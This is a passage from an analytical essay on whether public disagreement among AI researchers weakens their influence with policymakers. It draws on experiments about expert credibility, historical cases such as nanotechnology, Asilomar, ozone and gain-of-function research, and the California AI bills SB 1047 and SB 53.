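Most of this evidence comes from citizens, so it applies to researchers' standing with policymakers only if policymakers react similarly. Hanimann (2024), in *Experts*, tested this by giving the same experiment to 1,191 members of Swiss cantonal parliaments and 2,465 Swiss citizens. Each participant read a newspaper quotation from an expert who favoured either flu vaccination, which was contested, or bowel cancer screening, which was much less contested. Hanimann varied whether the expert worked for a university, the government or a company, whether the expert cited research or offered an opinion, and how strongly the expert called for action. Participants then rated the expert's credibility on a seven-point scale. The average ratings for flu vaccination were as follows.

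| | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| University expert who cites research and makes no strong call for action | 5.26 | 4.87 |
| Company expert who offers an opinion and calls strongly for action | 4.60 | 4.33 |
| Participant already disagrees with the expert | 4.29 | 3.63 |
| Participant already agrees with the expert | 5.49 | 5.11 |

Politicians and citizens responded to the same factors to a similar degree. For both groups, whether they already agreed with the expert mattered about twice as much as all the expert's characteristics combined, or more. This gives some support to the view that politicians listen to advice that suits them, although even those who disagreed with the expert saw some value in the expert. Strong advocacy significantly reduced an expert's credibility only on flu vaccination, so experts may need to be more careful about advocacy when the subject is already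 controversial.

Politicians who strongly believed that voters would hold them to account rated company experts more than half a point below university experts, while the ratings of politicians who felt less accountable showed no significant difference. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, so a politician facing a close race may discount their advice more than one with a safe seat would, whether the advice is a warning or a reassurance.

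Hanimann quoted only one expert at a time, so her results show that the two groups judge experts by similar standards, but not whether they react to a divided panel in the same way. Bosetti and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to assume that they do. When they repeated it with European business students, the students moved closer to the climate forecasts than the policymakers had, and seeing the individual models' estimates made no difference to them. A study of students alone would have missed the most useful finding about policymakers.

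Officials also have resources that readers of a news article lack. A committee can summon two experts who disagree, ask each what evidence would change their mind, and have its staff check the answers. This might make disagreement less damaging, or even informative. But officials also have more reason to use disagreement as an excuse, because they will get the blame for a costly decision.

The experiments on citizens also mostly measure credibility. Citizens do not decide which experts a minister meets, so their answers do not measure experts' access. Their support for a policy is at best an indirect measure of experts' influence, through the pressure that voters put on politicians.

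### Experiments and surveys about AI

The best-known experiments on the safety–ethics divide tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

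This is good evidence that the distraction claim is wrong about public opinion. People do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI's dangers. But committee time and research budgets are limited, and an experiment with headlines cannot show how politicians divide them. The headlines also did not show safety and ethics researchers attacking each other. Reading about such attacks might have made people less concerned about both kinds of harm.

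Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and Haas expected experts to gain influence under that condition. A majority supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. Researchers were disagreeing in public at the time, so their disputes evidently did not stop support from growing, though it might have grown faster without them. Both surveys predate the AI incidents and political fights of 2026.

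Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI. Some received stories and others received expert information, and the stories drew about as much engagement. Engagement is something close to a measure of access, since a legislator who follows a link has at least agreed to hear more. However, the experiment did not test whether legislators respond differently when experts disagree.

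There appears to be no published experiment that shows some lawmakers a united panel of AI researchers and others a divided one. It could work like this:

1. Ask legislators and their staff what they think of a proposed AI rule and how likely they consider the danger it addresses.
2. Give everyone the same summary of the rule, with short statements from ten real researchers. At random, make the panel unanimous, split seven to three, or split evenly.
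3. For the divided panels, vary what the researchers dispute: the size of the danger, whether the rule would work, or one another's honesty.
4. Give half of the people who see a divided panel a paragraph explaining why the researchers disagree.
5. Measure credibility by asking again about the danger, access by offering a briefing and recording which researchers people ask to meet, and influence by tracking support for the rule and, later, votes.

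If Stix and Maas are right, the divided panels should do worse on all three measures. If Jha and colleagues are right that policymakers can use disagreement once someone explains it, the explanatory paragraph should remove much of the loss. If interests determine officials' positions, their initial opinion of the rule should predict their final position far better than the panel does, and a split should matter mainly to those who already wanted to reject the rule.

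The organisers would have to tell participants afterwards how they had chosen the ten researchers, because a unanimous panel gives a false picture of a divided field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would also need about 390 legislators in each. That total of about 780 is more than three times the 232 officials in the experiment that Good Authority describes. The full design would need several thousand. A more realistic version would have three groups: one would see a unanimous panel, one a seven-to-three split, and one the same split with an explanation.

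## Earlier sciences that advised governments while united or divided

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on real decisions comes from other sciences that advised governments. In these cases, powerful people listened to experts for years and then either acted or didn't. But nobody randomly assigned the experts to be united or divided, so something other than unity may explain any of the outcomes. Stix and Maas used three cases to support their premise. They thought quarrelling had damaged nanotechnology, while cooperation had helped genetics and nuclear arms control. They gave each case one paragraph, and fuller accounts are less clear-cut.

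### Nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He used it to mean machines called molecular assemblers, which would position molecules precisely enough to build almost anything, including more assemblers. He expected them to end pollution and perhaps open up the solar system, but warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of a national programme of nanoscale research, thought such machines were impossible.

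The trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control each atom in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat and too sticky to work. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, because they would bring whole molecules together mechanically, much as a factory moves parts. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. He said that getting the right one takes something like an enzyme, and that the enzymes we know work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon. The disagreement was also about politics. In the introduction to the letters, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) explained that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support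 for the field. Drexler told Smalley that calming people with false claims of impossibility would eventually cause a backlash.

Stix and Maas think this exchange left people with a lasting caricature of the field. They draw on *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011), which argues that the journalists were doing boundary work as well as the two men. Publications close to the scientific journals, but also aimed at other readers, had reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions. On this account, the split that policymakers saw came partly from how these publications presented the debate.

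The early advocates of nanotechnology in the United States lost out to scientists who took up the subject later. Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, followed the field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, congressional hearings and hundreds of articles. Drexler's circle, based at the Foresight Institute, had access to Congress before most scientists took an interest, and Drexler testified in 1992 at a hearing chaired by Al Gore. During the 1990s chemists and physicists adopted his term "nanotechnology" but redefined it as any work at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which covered much of what they already did. They also echoed his enthusiasm when they lobbied for money. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme, in January 2000.

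A few months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Scientists who had benefited from Drexler's vision now needed to distance themselves from it. A Stanford biophysicist said that researchers had to "divorce" themselves from "the lunatic fringe". At a congressional hearing in April 2003, Drexler's allies still dominated the discussion of long-term dangers. But they were absent from the initiative's main workshop on social implications that December, and their work received no government money. Meanwhile, public funding for nanotechnology research grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union.

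Drexler's supporters also lost what they most wanted from the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. An earlier version of the bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The New Atlantis, a magazine that took Drexler's side, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* relayed a different explanation from the group's president, who said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

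The published quarrel can't have caused the change, because the House passed the bill on 20 November 2003 and the letters didn't appear until 1 December. Smalley's earlier attacks may have contributed to it.

Nanotechnology as a whole gained money and standing while its experts were fighting, but Drexler's camp lost. Whether policymakers lost too depends on whether he was right. A history of new fields by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggests that his supporters hurt themselves by courting a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and by disparaging the scientists they needed to recruit. It adds that doubts about feasibility might fully explain his field's slow growth. The National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and, according to Drexler's own summary, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that his analysis rested on accepted science but that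 theoretical calculations weren't enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* doubted that a shortage of money explained the missing experiments, since leading proponents had kept publishing calculations.

Stix and Maas's complaint about a missed chance to discuss responsible development still partly holds, because the change to the bill shut down one official inquiry into a possible danger. But Granqvist and Laurila also found that the alarm raised by Joy and by a bestselling novel about escaped nanomachines pushed the government to include ethical and social questions in the research it sponsored. A less divided field might have raised fewer of these questions.

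### Genetics

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 eleven prominent researchers, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments. The following February about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the likely danger, using physical barriers and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, based its 1976 guidelines on their statement.

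Agreement was harder to reach than the conference's reputation suggests. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he wanted to end the pause without new rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, warned that provisional advice would become law. According to several accounts, the outcome was partly due to lawyers at the meeting, who told the scientists that they could face lawsuits and outside regulation if something went wrong. The final statement passed with only a few votes against.

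The organisers had also made agreement easier by keeping biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. A group called Science for the People asked in an open letter for laboratory workers and the public to have a say in the decisions, without success. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) the historian Susan Wright argued that by treating the problem as one of laboratory safety, scientists kept control of decisions that others might have claimed. Stix and Maas cite a kinder view, that the scientists' openness helped inform public debate. Journalists did attend, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

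The biologists didn't stay united. When Harvard planned a new laboratory in 1976, biologists spoke on both sides at hearings of the Cambridge city council, which halted the riskier experiments for several months. Congress then considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Many biologists lobbied against them, citing new evidence that the usual laboratory bacterium was harmless, and none of the bills became law.

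Geneticists had influence, since they largely wrote their own rules and avoided legislation. But they were asking officials to endorse limits the geneticists had already accepted. The government had little reason to refuse, because it already funded the laboratories and no industry was fighting the limits. Agreement among researchers probably matters most when, as in this case, they can carry out the policy themselves.

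### Arms control

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet systems for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. A group of American experts argued that such defences were dangerous, though most people would assume they were good. The experts reasoned that both countries would be safer if both stayed vulnerable, because if one could protect its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through, or might fear an attack that it could no longer deter.

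*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how this theory became American policy, spread to Soviet experts and ended up in the treaty. Adler counts its supporters as an epistemic community but describes them as "an aggregation of several factions". *Adler: The Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), a reader's notes on the article, quotes his account of the two main factions. One thought that wars came from clashing national interests, while the other thought that weapons themselves created tension. Both wanted arms control in the short term, and hardly anyone in either faction rejected the other's recommendations. Some scientists who preferred general disarmament also supported arms control as a temporary measure.

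This case fits Stix and Maas's remedy, an incompletely theorised agreement, better than it fits their warning. It is harder to reconcile with a strict requirement of shared causal beliefs, because the factions shared a theory of missile defence but not of war.

The arms controllers also faced a rival school of strategists who thought that nuclear weapons were usable. In 1946 William Borden had written that a nuclear war could be won, and had discussed active defences. According to Adler, most senior officers thought the arms controllers' theories odd. The rivalry became very public in 1969, when President Nixon proposed a missile defence called Safeguard. Albert Wohlstetter, whose studies of vulnerable bombers and missiles had shaped strategic analysis at the RAND Corporation, testified for it and accused scientists on the other side of errors in their calculations. The professional society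 for operations research investigated at his request and largely took his side in 1971. By then the arms controllers had lost in the Senate, where the vice-president's tie-breaking vote saved Safeguard.

The treaty came less than three years after that defeat. The experts who opposed missile defence had long had access to government, partly through the science advisory committee that President Eisenhower brought into the White House after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. They had also met Soviet scientists regularly. Adler argues that their ideas made it possible to think of superpower cooperation as arms control at all. Nixon and the Soviet leadership had other reasons to want a deal, including cost and better relations, and nobody can say how a less organised group of experts would have fared. But the bitter dispute among strategists over missile defence didn't prevent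 the treaty.

### Ozone

Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol while scientists still disagreed about how to explain the most alarming evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful sunlight. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, others blamed movements of air, and others suspected natural chemicals linked to the solar cycle.

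Aircraft flew into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 to find out what was causing it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, two weeks before the research teams announced their first results, which pointed strongly to chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had played no part in the talks. The parties agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to revise the targets as the science developed.

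Most atmospheric scientists agreed that CFCs would deplete ozone if their use kept growing, so ozone isn't an example of a divided field influencing policy. A large international assessment had set out this shared view in 1986. Scientists were much less sure how much ozone would be lost. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 16%, but its 1984 estimate was 2% to 4%. Haas studied the case and credited an epistemic community with shaping the negotiations and identifying specific policies.

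Limiting CFCs also cost so little that even the smaller estimates of ozone loss could justify it. Only a few companies made CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, began to support international limits in 1986.

### Gain-of-function research

Virologists were much more openly split when the American government acted on gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work would help identify dangerous strains in nature, while critics said an escape could start a pandemic.

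In July 2014 a group of critics, the Cambridge Working Group, issued a statement calling for the riskiest experiments to be curtailed until the dangers had been properly assessed. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing controls were adequate. Together the two statements drew hundreds of scientists' signatures. That October the White House paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked advisers to review the risks.

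The pause suggests that disunity does not generally paralyse governments. In this case the dispute was almost a reason for the pause, since officials could stop the work while they found out who was right. It also helped that ministers and journalists were already worried about accidents, because that summer government laboratories had possibly exposed dozens of staff to anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storeroom. The government was also paying for the research, so it could stop the work without a new law or anyone's consent.

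The critics won a partial victory, and neither side got quite what it had asked for in 2014. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted about half of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

### Climate science and economics

Climate scientists have had limited influence on policy despite their broad agreement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has published joint assessments since 1990. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing recent warming. Yet in 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Annual worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than in 1990.

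One explanation is that policymakers didn't see the agreement. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few physicists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, helped keep up the appearance of an open scientific dispute, somewhat like the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model. In a 2002 memo, a strategist advised American Republicans to keep stressing scientific uncertainty, because voters' views would change if they thought the science was settled. People who opposed regulation evidently thought that visible disagreement helped their cause.

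I find the other explanation, cost, at least as persuasive when climate is set beside ozone.

Atmospheric scientists reported on ozone depletion and global warming through similar international assessments, and by the late 1990s they agreed about warming at least as well as they had about ozone in 1987. But only a few factories made CFCs, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals, whereas fossil fuels powered most of the world's economy. These are the most closely matched cases in this history, and they suggest that a costly policy can stall no matter how well experts agree.

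Economists, by contrast, have kept their place in government despite arguing in public about matters as basic as whether government spending can end a recession. In 2009 more than 200 of them signed a newspaper advertisement against President Obama's stimulus plan while others campaigned for it, and Congress passed the plan within weeks. In 2013 Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller shared a Nobel Prize although they disagree about whether financial markets price assets sensibly. Governments still employ economists in large numbers and give them posts, such as running central banks, that other social scientists rarely get.

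Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan looked for the reasons in *The Superiority of Economists* (2015). They found that economics has a clear hierarchy, in which a few departments have great influence over training, hiring and the main journals, and that economists are unusually confident that they can fix problems. Economists therefore share methods and a view of whose work is good, even when they disagree about answers. This gives them cohesion in Cross's sense without unanimity. In *Do economists make policies?* (2014), Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman argued that much of economists' influence doesn't depend on anyone taking their advice. Officials who have learned to think in terms of incentives and efficiency, or who use tools such as cost–benefit analysis, are already applying economics. Disagreements between individual economists hardly affect that kind of influence.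 It took decades to build, though, and economists have the advantage that every government must manage a budget.

### Rival advisers in the pandemic

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised ministers on COVID-19 by agreeing a common position. In May 2020 Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, set up a rival called Independent SAGE, which held its meetings in public. Löblová, in *Shadow expertise*, studied it together with a similar Czech group. Both unofficial groups claimed to complement the official advisers, and some people belonged to an official and an unofficial group at the same time. Members used the media heavily but also tried to reach decision-makers personally. Löblová criticises research on epistemic communities for too often studying one expert group and the policymakers it advises while ignoring others who compete for the policymakers'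 attention.

Scientists disagreed more sharply that autumn. On 20 September Boris Johnson, the prime minister, heard from several of them, including some who opposed broad lockdowns. The next day SAGE advised him to consider imposing a short lockdown immediately. He declined, then imposed a longer one in November. Hearing from the dissenters may have made it easier for him to wait. But he was also under heavy pressure from his party and the Treasury to keep businesses open, and may have sought out dissenters for that reason, since the sequence of meetings is consistent with both explanations.

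### What the comparison can and cannot prove

The table sorts the cases by how much the experts agreed at the time of the decision and whether policy followed their advice. Nanotechnology appears twice because the outcome differed for its two camps.

| | Policy largely followed the advice | Policy largely did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts mostly agreed on the main point | Genetics after Asilomar; ozone | Climate science |
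| Experts agreed within a coalition but faced expert rivals | ABM Treaty; mainstream nanotechnology | Drexler's camp in nanotechnology; SAGE in September 2020 |
| Experts were openly split | Gain-of-function pause (for the critics); economics | |

At most, the table shows that unity is neither sufficient for influence, given climate science, nor necessary, given the gain-of-function pause. It can't show whether unity makes influence more likely, because Stix and Maas chose their cases to illustrate an argument, and the others are here largely because they complicate that argument. The empty cell doesn't mean that divided experts never fail, since their failures seldom leave behind a famous treaty or conference for historians to study.

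Whether a field counts as united or divided also depends on who counts as a member. Nanotechnology was a united science that won a large budget if we exclude Drexler, as many chemists wished to. If we count Wohlstetter as an arms controller, then arms control was a divided field when it achieved the ABM Treaty. Historians who draw these boundaries after the event will be tempted to exclude the people who lost.

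After a policy succeeds, the experts behind it also tend to look more united than they were. People remember Asilomar more for its agreement than for Watson's objections, and the chlorine explanation of the ozone hole now seems so obvious that it is easy to forget governments signed the ozone treaty without it.

Political demand is even harder to separate from unity, because it may produce both agreement and influence. Haas reports that John Ikenberry, who studied the economists planning for the years after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters away from political conflict. If experts agree more easily and governments act more readily on uncontroversial subjects, governments will follow united experts more often even if unity has no effect. The studies Haas collected compared countries with and without an active expert community, and policymakers' views before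 and after its involvement. These comparisons are a reasonable test of whether experts matter. A test of unity would have to start from a list of expert recommendations compiled without regard to whether governments adopted them, judge the level of disagreement from documents of the time, and compare decisions with similar costs and opponents.

### The cases most like AI

Gain-of-function research is probably the closest match to AI safety. In both fields, the people who understand the danger best include those whose work might cause it, and some of them think that work is also the best protection. Researchers in both fields are arguing about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so neither side can point to a record of deaths. Accidents can bring such a dispute to politicians' attention without settling it.

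The dispute over nanotechnology resembles the one over AI safety in its arguments about legitimacy. Critics accused Drexler of science fiction and of frightening the public, much as critics accuse people who warn about AI. His institute also took an early interest in AI. However, chemists could dismiss Drexler as an outsider whose machines didn't exist. Opponents will find it much harder to shut out Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind AI systems that already exist.

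Asilomar is a poor guide by comparison, although people often propose it as a model. A few hundred academics with public grants could stop their own experiments, and they gave up little money by doing so. AI companies have investors and competitors, and they have nothing like the CFC makers' substitutes unless safer methods work as well as Gleave hopes. The ABM Treaty is more useful to people who want an international agreement, because its supporters succeeded without agreeing on why wars happen, though they had a specific measure to propose and two governments with reasons to want it.

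The main weakness of the gain-of-function comparison is that Washington could stop paying for those experiments, whereas private companies pay for most advanced AI. A government that wants to restrain these companies usually needs to pass a law, which gives opponents time to find dissenting experts and legislators who will quote them. AI looks more like climate change here, and a split among researchers may do more harm than it did in the gain-of-function debate of 2014.

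## AI policy decisions on which researchers took opposite sides

Opponents of regulation found experts and legislators who supported their position in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Hinton and Bengio campaigned for it, and LeCun campaigned against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. Comparing the two bills is unusually useful because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both and Newsom decided on both.

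### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive adaptations of them. Its aim was to prevent "critical harm". In the text that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, this included mass deaths from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that someone made or used with a model's help. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. A company developing such a model had to:

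1. secure it against theft before training began, and be able to shut it down;
2. publish a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown;
3. take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and hold the model back if the risk was still unreasonable;
4. hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the bill's main duties "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry. Two months later four professors used much the same phrase in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They admitted that they did not know exactly what form the dangers would take or when, but thought them likely enough to justify safety testing. The other two signatories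 were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a similar statement in September from staff at leading AI companies, although OpenAI opposed the bill.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was most worried about how SB 1047 would affect open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thought companies would stop releasing them, and The Nation (2024) quoted his prediction that "AI start-ups will just die". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for AI regulation were sensible but that SB 1047 was not.

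Politicians cited Fei-Fei Li more than any other opponent of California's AI bill. Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the current wave of AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would hold developers liable when other people misused their models, and said it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She also thought the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would deter programmers who build on open-source models.

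Li's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio was mostly over whether the bill would work and what it would cost, and little of it was about the chance of a catastrophe. She said the bill would fail to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", which suggests that she took its purpose seriously. Some of the disagreement was over what the bill said. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their own control, and the Assembly committee had explained this in June. Legislators could settle that point by reading the bill, without choosing between the two scientists.

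### How politicians and lobbyists used the researchers

The day after Li's article appeared, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener. She said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", that the tests the bill relied on did not yet exist, and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren, made similar points to Newsom on 15 August (Roll Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Fortune (2024) described her and the eight as siding with Li.

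Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo (2024) came closest to doing what Stix and Maas had feared when they told the Speaker of the California Assembly that there was "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about its scope, categories and definitions. They cited this disagreement, along with the immaturity of safety tests, as a reason to conclude that the state lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law.

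Their footnotes relied partly on the safety–ethics divide. They cited a 2020 paper in which Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe criticised how safety researchers had framed their subject. They also cited the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of claims about powerful AI, and said her testimony to Congress contradicted many of the bill's assumptions. Ethics researchers generally want companies to face more regulation, but their work was used here to help argue against it.

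This is direct evidence that policymakers have used researchers' disagreement as an argument, but weaker evidence that the argument changed anything. Lofgren and Eshoo also raised competition with China, the value of open-source software and the case for leaving the matter to Congress, any of which might have been enough for them to oppose the bill. Their party's committee staff included scientists and engineers, and the committee had held fifteen hearings on AI risks since 2019, so they had more to base an opinion on than a few newspaper articles. The Assembly passed the bill nine days after they wrote.

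Business groups also used researchers' opposition to the bill. The day after Li's article appeared, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted it in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* cited "national AI leaders" among the bill's opponents and dismissed the dangers it addressed as "science fiction fantasies". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quoted the eight members of Congress. Newsom could therefore have seen the same argument in Li's article, in letters from politicians who agreed with her and in lobbyists' appeals quoting those politicians. He should have counted these as fewer than three independent opinions, much as the imaginary policymaker should count a camp of like-minded experts as one.

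Lovely points out in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, an article sympathetic to the bill, that neither the congressional letter nor Pelosi's statement mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI start-up. The start-up's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. Politicians who presented Li as an academic authority left out information their readers might have wanted, though her ties to the start-up do not make her arguments wrong.

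The bill's supporters did some of the same things. A note beneath Bengio's article discloses that Senator Wiener's office helped to arrange it. The office also advertised the support of Hinton and Bengio, calling them the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Both sides asked legislators to defer to researchers' reputations, which is a poor way to settle questions about liability or the definition of a shutdown.

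### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not give disagreement among researchers as a reason for his veto. He disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role to play. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on large systems even for basic tasks, regardless of whether the setting was risky. Any Californian approach, he wrote, "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

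The researchers' split may have affected this last demand. Newsom wrote of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same seven words appear in Lofgren's letter to Wiener. Whoever drafted the veto had probably read that letter or one of those that followed it. Lofgren and Eshoo had treated disagreement as one sign that the evidence was inadequate, so Newsom could have encountered it as a complaint about evidence. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data".

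The governor's message shares wording with the letters, but that does not show that the letters changed his mind. Near the start of the message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many of those companies were lobbying for a veto. If he wanted to protect the industry, he could have asked for more evidence even if researchers had agreed.

### From the working group to SB 53

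After the veto, Newsom asked Li to help lead a group of researchers who would propose new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and that her company had raised $230 million. The other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Based on Dunlop's work on experts whom governments pick to justify their choices, we would expect the group's report to defend the veto.

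*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on particular bills. It recommended that companies disclose their safety practices, that outsiders assess their models, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that the state collect reports of AI incidents. It also argued that governments need not wait for harm to occur before acting, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. It expressed uncertainty about whether the people who warn of extreme risks were right, but pointed out that if they were, doing nothing would do great harm.

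Because that argument was conditional, people with different estimates of the danger could sign the same document. Raji contributed to it five years after publishing the paper that Lofgren and Eshoo cited as evidence of disagreement.

Wiener used the report in drafting SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the main provisions of the two bills.

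| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow it |
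| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to carry one out | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training for a first violation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

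It is unclear whether the experts disagreed less in 2025, which is one explanation for the different outcome. The working group seems to have found common ground between some critics and some supporters of regulation, but neither Hinton nor Bengio led it, and LeCun had not changed his opinion of the danger. Li may not have changed her mind either. In 2024 she had already called legislation "critical" and offered to work with Wiener, so the proposal probably moved further towards her position than she moved towards the proposal.

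The weaker content of SB 53 explains more. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the audits, which were among the main sources of complaint. But it kept a threshold based on model size, which had been Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It also applied most of its duties only to the richest companies, and still did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. Newsom signed it despite these objections, so he evidently found a size threshold acceptable when the duties attached to it were light.

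Industry positions had also changed. Anthropic had asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. Several trade associations still objected. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, because companies had less reason to fight a bill that mostly required them to publish documents, and several already published similar ones.

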